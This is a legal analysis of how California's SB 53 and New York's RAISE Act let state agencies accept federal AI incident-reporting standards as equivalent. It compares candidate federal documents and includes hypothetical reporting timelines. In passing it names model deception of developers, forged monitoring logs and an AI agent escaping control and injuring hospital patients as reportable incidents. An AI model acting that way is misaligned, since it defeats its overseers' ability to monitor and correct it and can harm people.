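Cal OES is mainly an emergency-management body. The California Senate Governmental Organization Committee (2023) described it as the state's "leadership hub during all major emergencies and disasters", with a role in coordinating state and federal resources. That experience is useful when an incident endangers people, but less clearly so for comparing federal AI standards with state law. The closest expertise is probably in its Cybersecurity Integration Center, where Cal OES has placed its page for SB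 53 reports. The reporting section of SB 53 gives Cal OES only one express rulemaking power, the power to designate.

DIGIT has broader powers than Cal OES. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets it make regulations to implement the whole law and consider extra reporting requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. DIGIT could probably still require this follow-up information, under a separate regulation, from a developer that has switched to a federal standard, because deemed compliance covers only the duties in subdivision three of section 1422. SB 53's reporting section gives Cal OES no comparable express power.

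The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also gives DIGIT its own funding through charges on large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer could use a designation without paying the charges. The department also has regulatory experience. The law firm Jones Walker notes its reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement and contrasts its role with California's choice of an emergency-services agency.

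Hochul proposed DIGIT only in January 2026, and her announcement gave no details of its structure or authority, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). DIGIT's portal, where large developers must register before 1 January 2027, opened on 10 November 2026 (Infobae, 2026). Frontier AI is only DIGIT's first task. The governor's office describes it as a central body for digital safety and technology governance in *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, so its staff may later have to divide their time between AI incident rules and other work.

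DIGIT can also draw on the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which Governor Hochul opened on the same day as the portal. The centre will work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, according to Infobae. *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, from the governor's office, announced $30 million in donations and $25 million from the state university system to establish the centre. About 80 researchers will test AI systems independently, CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reported. The interim directors are the computer scientists Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026).

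The centre may help less with designations than with frameworks. Its researchers could advise on whether a federal form collects the technical details needed to understand a loss of control, but lawyers would need to compare deadlines and legal duties. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what AI companies disclose publicly. Incident reports are confidential, so unless DIGIT shared them, the centre could not check whether reports filed under a federal standard were as informative as those filed under the state's rules.

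## What must a federal standard contain to count as equivalent?

Cal OES and DIGIT can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it meets two conditions:

1. The reporting condition: its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's.
2. The purpose condition: its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

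Neither statute defines "substantially equivalent" or "stricter", so each agency would have to work out what those words mean when it considered its first designation.

### The purpose condition

The purpose condition depends on what a document is meant to do, not on whether it works. A federal rule intended to prevent catastrophic AI incidents would meet the condition even if it never prevented one. A data-breach rule written to protect consumers from identity theft would fail it, even if the rule happened to cover stolen model weights and required a report within a day.

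A general cybersecurity rule is a harder case. The states' definition of catastrophic risk covers only risks from a frontier developer's work with a frontier model, so an attack on a power grid that involved no such model would fall outside it, even if the attack killed far more than 50 people. Most cyberattacks don't involve frontier models, so a rule covering all of them arguably has a different purpose. But the clauses do not require reducing catastrophic risk to be the document's only or main purpose, so the rule might qualify if it had a chapter on frontier models.

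Federal drafters might also set a different threshold for a catastrophe. A rule aimed at AI incidents that could kill more than 100 people would probably still meet the purpose condition, because any such incident also exceeds the states' threshold of 50. But the rule might not meet the reporting condition if the higher threshold meant that developers did not have to report an incident that killed 60.

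### Comparing the reporting requirements

Cal OES must compare a federal standard with the incident-reporting requirements in "this section", according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The New York State Senate's text requires DIGIT to compare the standard with the requirements in "subdivision three". An agency would probably look at six points.

| Point | California | New York | A federal standard would be looser if it... |
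|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | covered only companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Which events | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | covered only incidents that injure someone |
| What starts the clock | Discovery | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | started the clock when the company finished its investigation |
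| Deadline | 15 days, plus 24-hour notice of imminent danger | 72 hours, plus 24-hour notice of imminent danger | allowed 30 days |
| Contents | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | The same, but outside subdivision three | asked only for the date and the company's name |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT | sent reports only to an industry association |

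A federal rule limited to large companies would leave out some developers that the state laws cover. The practical loss might be small, because a smaller developer would still have to report to the state unless it made a declaration of intent. An agency could try to designate such a rule only for the companies the rule covers.

A federal standard has to cover roughly the same incidents as the state laws, though it does not have to copy their wording. Deception by a model is probably the easiest kind to leave out, because it can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists only the other three kinds in its summary of SB 53. A federal standard with the same omission would be looser than both state laws.

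An exemption for government work could also keep a federal standard from being equivalent. Both statutes exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, as Public.Law and Counsel Stack show. That exclusion affects only the two kinds of incident that depend on catastrophic risk, which are harm from such a risk and deception by a model. If a federal agency were lawfully using a frontier model and the model escaped its operators' control and injured someone, the developer would still have to report that to the states, whereas a federal rule that exempted all government use would not require a report.

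The 24-hour emergency notice is probably part of "critical safety incident reporting," so an equivalent federal standard would have to include it. Both statutes put the emergency duty in the same subdivision as the ordinary reporting duty and make the ordinary duty "subject to" the emergency one. A developer could argue that the notice falls outside "reporting" because both statutes use the verb "report" for the ordinary duty and "disclose" for the emergency one.

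The two tests differ in scope only on the contents of a report. California's list of contents is in subdivision (a) of the same section as the clause, so Cal OES can take it into account. New York's list is in subdivision one, but DIGIT only has to compare the federal standard with subdivision three. A federal form that required less information than New York's could therefore pass DIGIT's test. Designation is optional, so DIGIT could still refuse it, and would have good reason to if the copies it received would contain too little information.

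Under both clauses, the federal standard does not need to require reports to the state, but neither clause makes the same allowance for a standard that requires no reports to government. A duty to report only to an industry association would be hard to call equivalent to a duty to inform a public agency. New York's copy requirement also presupposes that developers report to "federal authorities".

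### Does the standard have to be enforceable?

A federal standard can qualify without being legally binding. Both clauses expressly allow guidance documents, and both refer to a document that "imposes or states" standards. The mention of guidance and the words "or states" would serve no purpose if only binding rules qualified.

State law also fills much of the gap in enforcement, because a developer that files a declaration of intent is then legally bound by guidance that would otherwise be voluntary.

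Guidance must set a standard definite enough for a developer to violate. "Developers should report within 72 hours" does this, despite the word "should", because anyone can check whether a developer reported in time. "Developers may wish to consider informing the government" sets no standard, because a developer could stay silent and still act consistently with it.

### Stricter on one point, looser on another

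The statutes do not say how an agency should treat a federal standard that is stricter than state law in one way and looser in another. Suppose a federal rule required reports within 24 hours but did not cover deception by a model. Cal OES could require the rule to match or exceed state law on every point, and the rule would fail. Or it could judge the rule as a whole and decide that a deadline 14 days shorter made up for the omission.

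The wording gives some support to each approach. The federal standards must be equivalent to or stricter than "those required" by the state, which suggests comparing the two lists of requirements. The word "substantially" allows for differences, but it is unclear whether an agency can ignore only small ones or can also offset large ones.

Two differences can reasonably offset each other when they affect the same thing. For example, the deadline and the event that starts the clock together determine when a report arrives. Suppose a federal rule allowed 48 hours from the time a developer confirmed an incident. New York's clock starts on reasonable belief, which might come a day before confirmation, but its deadline is longer, so the two reports would arrive at about the same time.

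A short reporting deadline cannot make up for a federal rule's omission of a kind of incident. If a model deceives its developer and the rule does not cover deception, nobody in government receives a report, even if the rule requires developers to report thefts quickly. An agency that designated the rule anyway would give up information that the legislature decided to collect. It would also have trouble defending that choice in court, because the statute provides no method for weighing speed against coverage.

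### Three invented standards

The three federal standards in this table are invented. All three meet the purpose condition, apply to every frontier developer, and call for reports that have the same contents as the state forms and go to a federal agency. The two binding rules also require 24-hour notice of imminent danger for the incidents they cover.

| Invented federal standard | California | New York |
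|---|---|---|
| A rule requiring reports of all four kinds of incident within 10 days of discovery | Could pass, because the deadline is five days shorter than the state's | Probably fails, because it allows more than three times as long as the state does |
| A rule requiring reports of any theft of model weights within 72 hours of discovery | Probably fails, because it leaves out most critical safety incidents | Probably fails for the same reason |
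| Guidance asking for "prompt" reports of all four kinds of incident | Probably fails, because "prompt" sets no definite deadline | Probably fails for the same reason |

California could accept the 10-day rule as equivalent while New York rejects it. DIGIT might treat a four-day deadline as substantially equivalent to 72 hours, but ten days would be hard to justify. New York's legislature copied most of California's reporting section but chose a much shorter deadline, which suggests that it thought the difference mattered.

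If Cal OES designated the 10-day federal rule and DIGIT did not, a developer that discovered an incident at 9 a.m. on 1 March, with no earlier reason to suspect it, would have to report to DIGIT by 9 a.m. on 4 March and to the federal agency by 11 March. It would not have to report to Cal OES if it had declared in California that it would comply through the federal rule.

If California adopted the 48-hour deadline that the November recommendations propose, the 10-day rule would fail in both states. A 72-hour rule could then qualify in New York but not in California, since DIGIT could easily designate it if its deadline ran from the same point as New York's.

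The weight-theft rule covers thefts that hurt nobody, which neither state requires developers to report. But it leaves out loss of control, deception, and harm from a catastrophic risk that involves no theft. It also covers only part of the states' first category. If an intruder altered a model's weights without copying them and someone died as a result, only state law would require a report.

It would be hard for Cal OES to designate that rule for thefts alone and have developers report everything else to the state, because the reporting condition refers to "critical safety incident reporting", a term that covers all four kinds of incident. The clause gives partial designation some support, since it deems a developer compliant only "to the extent" that the developer meets the federal standard. But if a court read "to the extent" literally, as it might for the 24-hour notice, a developer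 that met the theft rule would not have to report a loss of control to anyone. Designating several partial rules would face the same objection, because each document has to satisfy the conditions by itself.

The guidance covers the right incidents, and its voluntary status does not disqualify it, but it asks for "prompt" reports without defining the term. One developer might take "prompt" to mean two days and another three weeks, and a state attorney general would struggle to prove that either had missed the deadline. The federal agency could fix this by amending the guidance to specify a number of days.

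### The same phrase in fair-housing law

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has applied the phrase "substantially equivalent" for decades under the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 federal law against housing discrimination. HUD refers complaints to state and local agencies, and helps fund them, if it has certified that the laws they enforce are substantially equivalent to the federal one. HUD judges state law against federal law, which is the reverse of the comparison in the AI clauses. Its practice does not bind Cal OES or DIGIT, but it is a detailed example of how an agency can use the phrase.

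HUD certifies an agency in two phases, under regulations set out in eCFR's *Certification and Funding of State and Local Fair Housing Enforcement Agencies* (2007). In the first, HUD decides whether the state or local law is adequate "on its face". Its lawyers help review the law against a list of criteria, according to HUD's *Frequently Asked Questions About Substantial Equivalence Certification*. For example, the law must give people at least 180 days to file a complaint, and its exemptions must not substantially reduce the housing it covers. If the law passes, HUD can grant the agency interim certification for up to three years.

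In the second phase, HUD decides whether the law is also adequate "in operation". It can inspect the agency on site and check whether the agency starts work on complaints within 30 days, finishes investigating within 100 days or explains the delay, and obtains suitable relief for victims. An agency that passes can be certified for up to five years. If the agency's performance later falls short, HUD can offer help and an improvement plan, then suspend the certification for up to 180 days, and then withdraw it.

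The first phase resembles a point-by-point comparison. HUD's criteria are mandatory, and under the regulations a state cannot make up for a broad exemption by offering larger damages. A state agency that followed this model would reject the hypothetical weight-theft rule because its coverage is too narrow, regardless of its deadline.

HUD also looks beyond the literal text in this phase. The regulations in the eCFR direct it to consider court decisions, agency directives and official interpretations of the law. Under the same approach, the guidance on "prompt" reports could still count as equivalent. If the federal agency had published an official interpretation that "prompt" meant within 48 hours, a state agency could reasonably read the two together.

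A recent dispute over HUD's test concerned laws broader than the federal one. In September 2025, HUD sent state and local agencies new funding guidance. Roth's *FY2025 Guidance Package for the Fair Housing Assistance Program* said that local laws might no longer count as substantially equivalent if they protected traits beyond the seven in the federal act, such as sexual orientation or source of income. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued in March 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the federal act set "a floor—not a ceiling" and cited a HUD regulation under which a law with extra protections can still qualify. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Secures Victory in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026) reported that HUD confirmed the guidance was no longer in effect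 and that the parties agreed to dismiss the case.

The words "or stricter than" prevent the same dispute over the AI clauses. Cal OES could decline to designate a federal rule with a 24-hour deadline, but not because the rule was too strict to be equivalent.

The AI clauses provide much less support for a test like HUD's performance phase. The California Attorney General's complaint lists the four things that the Fair Housing Act requires HUD to compare: the rights protected, the procedures the agency follows, the remedies available to it and the availability of judicial review. Comparing procedures partly involves looking at what an agency does in practice. Under the AI clauses, only the standards a document "imposes or states" and its purpose matter. The clauses also allow an agency to designate guidance that no federal body enforces, so there may be no enforcement record to assess.

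Whether equivalence is judged by a rule's text or by the agency's performance would matter if a federal agency neglected its own rule. Suppose a federal rule required reports within 72 hours, but the agency in charge routinely accepted them after three weeks and never penalised anyone. The rule would fail a test like HUD's, which considers performance. If judged by its text, it would still be equivalent, and neither state agency would have to revoke its designation.

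Performance can still influence designation, because both agencies can choose whether to designate a standard. Cal OES could wait a year to see whether developers were reporting on time under a new federal rule before proposing to designate the rule. After a designation, DIGIT could notice a problem more easily than Cal OES, because each copy it received would show when the developer had filed the federal report. Cal OES might not learn that reports were late unless the federal agency told it.

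## What happens while no federal standard exists?

Developers must follow the state rules in full, because deemed compliance becomes available only after a state agency has designated a federal document. Until then, a frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents to each state.

SB 53's reporting duty has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from 1 January 2027. Neither duty has an end date, and neither clause suspends the duty while a federal standard is being prepared. The legislatures could instead have delayed the duties until a federal rule took effect, or ended them after a few years.

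A developer cannot avoid state incident reporting by declaring its intent before any document has been designated. Both clauses cover only a developer that intends to follow a designated document, so a declaration that names any other document has no legal effect. A developer that told both states in January 2027 that it would report incidents to a federal cybersecurity agency would still have to report them to each state on time.

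Information can still reach the federal government through the states. According to CounselStack's copy of the California statute, Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the federal government. New York lets DIGIT pass them to other governmental entities, so DIGIT could send a report to Cal OES, but SB 53 would still require the developer itself to report.

### The position in December 2026

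Neither Cal OES nor DIGIT appears to have proposed or adopted a designation by the start of December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In May 2026, Cal OES's web page for SB 53 reports, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, mentioned no federal alternative. For New York, a compliance guide that the National Law Review published on 30 November gives the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines without mentioning a designated federal standard, and no news report since August seems to have mentioned a proposal. Journalists and law firms could easily miss a proposal at an early stage. The authoritative records are the California Regulatory Notice Register and the New York State Register.

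A proposal published in December would come too late for 1 January. In New York, the 60-day comment period would last until at least late January. In California, a regulation normally has to reach the Secretary of State by 30 November to take effect on 1 January. The next ordinary date is 1 April, though an emergency regulation could take effect sooner.

The agencies also have very little to designate. After Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, the law firm Davis Polk wrote that "no such federal incident-reporting standards exist to date". That had not obviously changed by the end of the year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that a business leaders' group was still calling for mandatory AI incident reporting, while Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill that would expand such reporting.

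Several existing or planned federal documents are close enough to be worth checking against the two statutory conditions, which concern a document's reporting standards and its purpose.

| Federal document | Does it set incident-reporting requirements? | Whom does it bind? | Is it aimed at catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical-infrastructure cyber reporting law (CIRCIA) | Yes, for cyber incidents and ransom payments, once its final rule takes effect | Most larger companies in 16 sectors | Probably not |
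| CAISI's testing agreements | Not in the terms announced in 2024 | Developers that sign | Largely |
| Federal cyber-testing framework | Not in the plan as OpenAI described it | Unclear | Partly |
| White House Accord | Not in press summaries | Nobody legally; six companies signed | Unclear |
| NIST's AI risk guidance | General advice, with no deadline for telling the government | Nobody | Partly |

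### CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the only one of these that clearly creates a duty to report incidents to the federal government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has to write the detailed rule, and it published a proposal in April 2024. Under the proposal, a company must report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying it. The company must also send further reports when it learns something substantially new.

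None of these duties applies yet. CISA missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final rule and sent it to the White House budget office for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting that review on 10 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* projected that it would take effect in early 2027. CIRCIA is already federal law, but if a state designated it now, developers would have no reporting requirement to meet under it.

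The proposed rule's timing fits the state laws well. Its 72-hour deadline and "reasonably believes" trigger are close to New York's and stricter than California's 15 days from discovery. But the rule does not require 24-hour notice of imminent danger, as the states do, because its 24-hour deadline applies only to ransom payments.

The proposed rule would also cover a different group of companies, generally any company in one of 16 critical-infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business under federal size standards. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would be covered. Information technology is one of the sectors, so a large frontier developer would probably have to report. A start-up with a few dozen employees might not have to, even if it had trained a frontier model, unless one of the rule's exceptions to the small-business threshold applied.

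The biggest mismatch is in which events a company must report. A covered cyber incident must jeopardise an information system, or the information on it, without lawful authority and have substantial effects. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, only the first fits this definition reasonably well. If intruders broke into a developer's network and copied a model's weights, the developer would probably have to report the theft to CISA, even if nobody was hurt.

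A catastrophic risk can cause harm without a cyber incident. If a model helped a group make a nerve agent, for example, the developer's computers might have worked normally throughout. A model that deceives its developer is harder to classify. Forged monitoring logs arguably compromise the integrity of the developer's information, but it is doubtful that the forgery alone would have a substantial enough effect to qualify.

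CIRCIA also differs from the state laws on loss of control, because it places the reporting duty on the organisation that experiences the incident. Suppose a developer's AI agent escapes and disables a hospital's systems, injuring a patient. The hospital might have to report to CISA, while the developer, whose own systems were unharmed, might not. Both state laws require the developer to report, and it is usually better placed to explain why the agent escaped.

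CIRCIA probably fails the purpose condition as well. Mondaq describes CIRCIA's aim as improving the federal government's view of threats to critical infrastructure. Some of those threats may come from frontier models, but most do not, and nothing in the reported proposal is specifically about such models. CISA can still change details in the final rule, but it cannot easily make a law on cyber incidents require reports of a chemical attack that involved no breach.

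### CIRCIA's exception for similar reports

CIRCIA has its own way of sparing companies a second report. Under Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, a summary of the proposal, a company does not have to report to CISA if three things are true:

- another law already requires it to report substantially similar information to another federal agency;
- it must do so within a substantially similar time;
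- that agency and CISA have signed a "CIRCIA agreement" with a mechanism for sharing the information.

Suppose a power company must already report cyberattacks to the Department of Energy on a timetable similar to CISA's. One report to the department would be enough if the department and CISA had an agreement covering those reports. Otherwise, the company would have to report to both, even if the two forms were identical.

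CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) would require CISA to post each agreement publicly. An agreement would protect companies only until it expires or either side ends it, and each company would be responsible for checking that an agreement covers its report. CISA (2024) explained in an overview of the proposal that the company would also have to preserve certain data and records about the incident.

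The state clauses resemble the CIRCIA exception, but Cal OES or DIGIT can designate a federal standard by its own regulation, without asking the federal agency that wrote it. This makes designation easier, but it also means the federal agency has no duty to pass anything on to the state. Under a CIRCIA agreement, the other agency would share with CISA the substance of every report a company made to it. New York gets a similar result by requiring the developer to send DIGIT a copy. California's clause has no such requirement, though Cal OES could refuse to designate a federal standard until the agency responsible for it agreed to share reports.

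The state clauses allow more kinds of documents to count than CIRCIA's exception does. CIRCIA's exception applies only where the company has a legal duty to report to the other agency, while Cal OES and DIGIT can designate voluntary guidance. The state clauses also require the developer to declare its intent before relying on the federal standard, which CIRCIA's exception does not seem to require.

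CIRCIA's exception covers only reports to other federal agencies, so a report to Cal OES or DIGIT would not satisfy CIRCIA, however similar its contents. A developer whose breach met all three definitions would have to report separately to CISA, Cal OES and DIGIT, unless a CIRCIA agreement let it report to another federal agency instead of CISA.

### CAISI's agreements and the testing framework

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release so it could study what the models could do and how to reduce the risks.

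CAISI's testing agreements with AI companies have a purpose close to the one the clauses require, since CAISI's work covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But the agreements do not qualify under the clauses. A state can designate only a law, a regulation or a guidance document, and an agreement between an agency and a company is none of these. An agreement also binds only the company that signs it. And giving a tester access to a model is different from reporting an incident, which may occur months after testing ends. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that California should count such agreements towards compliance, but SB 53's equivalence clause does not.

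Even if an agreement included a promise to tell CAISI about serious incidents, Cal OES could not designate it. Cal OES could, however, consider a CAISI guidance document that made the same reporting a standard for all frontier developers, with a deadline and a definition of the incidents covered.

The federal framework for testing models' cyber capabilities might take a form that a state could designate. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* in July that the Trump administration hoped to have the framework in place by early August. He said it would establish "testing standards, timelines, and processes". Those timelines are for testing models, not for reporting incidents, which he mentioned separately as something a national framework should require of companies.

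A testing framework of that kind would therefore fail the reporting condition, even if it met the purpose condition by addressing cyberattacks that a model could carry out without human oversight. Adding a duty to report cyber incidents would not fix this, because the states also require reports of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that a model helped someone create. Cal OES would also struggle to designate the framework if officials kept part of it confidential, because California's rules require that the public be able to obtain documents incorporated into regulations.

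### The White House Accord and NIST's guidance

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to police themselves, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but is not legally enforceable.

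The accord is arguably a guidance document, because the president signed it and it describes how companies should behave. But a company could follow all three of those measures and never tell the government about an incident. An auditor might discover that a company had hidden a loss of control, but an audit months later is a poor substitute for a report within 72 hours or 15 days.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) and *Generative AI Profile* (2024) have fewer problems of form, since both are plainly federal guidance documents that anyone can use. The framework covers risks ranging from unfair decisions to physical harm, and the profile lists help with making chemical and biological weapons among the risks of generative AI. The clauses do not require a document to address only catastrophic risk, so the profile, at least, has a reasonable claim to meet the purpose condition.

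The framework's and the profile's advice on incidents is too general to meet the reporting condition. The framework recommends that organisations track incidents and communicate them to the people concerned, including affected communities. The profile advises organisations to report incidents in line with legal requirements. Neither sets a deadline for telling the government. Designating the profile would be circular, because a developer checking when it had to report would be referred back to the law the profile was meant to replace.

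In October 2026, NIST and two other federal agencies issued voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. These practices are closer to the subject of the clauses than general risk management is, but they would qualify only if they set definite reporting standards. Advice on containing an incident or preserving evidence would not be enough.

### Reporting from 1 January 2027

From 1 January 2027, a frontier developer covered by both laws must report each critical safety incident separately to Cal OES and DIGIT. Telling a federal agency does not change either deadline. In New York, the 24-hour notice does not replace the ordinary report. Wiley Rein reads the law this way, and DIGIT's website confirms that reading, according to Infobae.

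In a hypothetical example, a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on 4 January that intruders have copied a frontier model's weights. Nobody has been hurt, so this is not yet a critical safety incident. At 9 a.m. on 11 January, a hospital tells the developer that attackers using the stolen model have disabled its equipment and injured two patients, and that others are still in danger. The hospital's evidence is strong, but the developer doesn't confirm the link to its model until 9 a.m. on 14 January.

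| Recipient | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, if CIRCIA's rule were already in force as proposed | Reasonable belief on 4 January that a cyber incident has occurred | 9 a.m. on 7 January |
| Police or another suitable authority | Discovery on 11 January that patients are in imminent danger | 9 a.m. on 12 January |
| DIGIT | Facts learned on 11 January that support a reasonable belief | 9 a.m. on 14 January |
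| Cal OES | Discovery, on 11 or 14 January | 26 or 29 January |

The federal report would be due four days before either state's reporting period began. It could not mention the injured patients, because the developer would not yet know about them. New York's deadline falls at the moment the developer confirms the link, so a developer that waited for its investigation to finish would have no time to write the report. Because SB 53 does not define discovery, a cautious developer would count California's 15 days from 11 January.

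The simplest course is for a developer to write one report by New York's deadline, which is well before California's, and file it through both states' portals. The two forms require the same information, so the extra work would be small, and the developer may file an amended report in either state if it learns more later. Without a federal standard, having to apply several definitions and deadlines during an emergency is a greater burden than the paperwork.

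New York's starting date leaves one gap in the rules. If a developer determines on 30 December 2026 that an incident has occurred, the 72-hour reporting period would end on 2 January, when the RAISE Act will be in force, but it would have started before the Act took effect. The New York State Senate's text of section 1422 has no transitional rule for this, so the developer could argue that the duty does not cover a determination made in December. Reporting to DIGIT anyway would avoid the dispute. The developer would also have to report to Cal OES by 14 January if SB 53 applied.

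California has run its system for nearly a year without a designation. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for Cal OES's first annual summary, which may show how many incidents the agency has reviewed.

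## Why do EU rules and other states' laws not count?

Cal OES and DIGIT can designate only federal documents, because the equivalence clauses in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) refer to "federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents". So a developer that reports an incident on time to the European Commission or another state still has to report it to Cal OES and DIGIT.

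In New York's clause, "federal" describes guidance as well as "laws", so guidance from other governments does not qualify. The clause later calls the designated documents "such federal standards" and refers to reports sent to "federal authorities". California's clause lacks those phrases, but an adjective before a list normally applies to the whole list. SB 53 also names international standards where the legislature meant to include them, for example among the thresholds that California's Department of Technology must consider in its yearly recommendations on definitions.

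Other parts of the two laws make the same distinction. A developer can redact its published documents to comply with "any federal or state law", which does not include European law. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, but it has no such exception for contracts with foreign governments.

A foreign standard could still count indirectly. If a federal agency issued guidance adopting the European reporting timetable, that guidance would be a federal document, and either state could designate it as long as it met the usual conditions.

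### International standards in a safety framework

Both laws require a large frontier developer's published framework to describe how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards", and industry best practices. Under this disclosure duty, a company that follows a European standard must explain how, but following the standard does not reduce any of its other duties.

An EU commitment in a large frontier developer's framework can add to its duties under state law, because both states require the developer to comply with its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to report any theft of model weights to the European Union's AI Office within five days. Thieves copy the weights, nobody is hurt, and the developer reports the theft on the ninth day. The developer does not have to file an incident report with either state, but it has broken its own framework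 and could face a penalty in both.

### What OpenAI asked for

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California Assembly, OpenAI proposed much broader recognition. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Governor Newsom, the company asked the state to treat frontier developers as compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" or when they enter into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The CoP is the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

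The letter did not name SB 53, and it covered state requirements in general. The enacted clause differs from the request on four points.

| Point | OpenAI's request | SB 53's equivalence clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which duties? | State requirements for frontier developers in general | Incident reporting only |
| Whose standards? | The EU Code, similar frameworks, and agreements with federal agencies | Federal laws, regulations and guidance documents |
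| Signature or performance? | Signing the framework or entering the agreement | Declaring an intent to follow the document, then meeting its standards |
| Who decides? | The letter proposed no test or decision-maker for individual frameworks | Cal OES, by regulation, under a statutory test |

The third difference matters most when a company fails to comply. Under the wording of OpenAI's request, a company that signed the EU Code and then concealed an incident would still have counted as compliant in California because it had signed. Under the clause, a company that declares it will meet the designated standard and then fails to do so violates state law.

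Lehane also suggested "integrating the provisions" of the Code and of federal agreements into a compliance pathway. Such a pathway could have included a check on whether companies kept their promises, but his specific recommendation depended on whether they had signed.

The request for credit for federal agreements also failed. Such an agreement could displace SB 53 only if it was a contract and strictly conflicted with the state law. A promise to let a federal agency test a model would not conflict in this way, because a company can both allow the tests and report incidents to California.

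### When the clause entered the bills

The Assembly amended SB 53 on 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). OpenAI's letter therefore came between the second and third amendments.

The clause was most likely added in the last round of amendments. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in July, incident reports still went to the Attorney General. The enacted clause gives its powers to Cal OES, so it cannot have taken its final form until the bill made Cal OES the agency that receives the reports. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) links reporting to Cal OES to the amendments of 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill for a hearing on 11 September, describes the clause.

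This evidence does not rule out an earlier version that gave the Attorney General a similar power. The September analysis lists many changes made since the committee last passed the bill, but not the clause. The list also omits the move from the Attorney General to Cal OES, so the clause's absence from it proves little.

The timing makes it possible that OpenAI's letter influenced the clause. The governor's administration had received the letter a month before the September hearing. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said at the hearing that he had worked on the amendments with stakeholders "including the administration", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also described negotiations with the administration. However, nobody at the hearing discussed the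 letter or the clause, and the committee's analysis does not mention the letter.

Another explanation for the clause, which does not involve OpenAI, is that the bill's supporters also wanted a federal standard. Wiener told the hearing that one federal regulation would be ideal, though he said he was not holding his breath. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that frontier AI safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that the clause might lay the groundwork for "a national standard for adverse event reporting". Accepting a European standard would not help create a national one, but the committee did not explain why the clause left foreign rules out.

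New York's drafters kept California's limit to federal documents when they later added their own clause. In the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025, section 1422 dealt with penalties, as Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) shows. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendment introduced the clause, which the firm calls a "federal reciprocity provision". The clause was already in the amending bill on 8 January 2026, less than three weeks after Hochul signed the original act.

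### Should the states accept foreign compliance?

The main argument for accepting compliance with EU rules or other states' laws is that companies would do less duplicate work. Lehane wrote that the EU Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. A company operating in Europe, California and New York may have to apply three definitions of an incident and meet three deadlines while it is still trying to contain the damage.

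For incident reports, recognition would save less work than this suggests, because the state forms are short and a company would need most of the same information for a European report anyway. The company would mainly have fewer definitions and deadlines to check. Neither state prescribes particular safety standards for the frameworks, so a company can adapt the one it wrote for Europe, as long as it covers the ten topics and the company publishes it.

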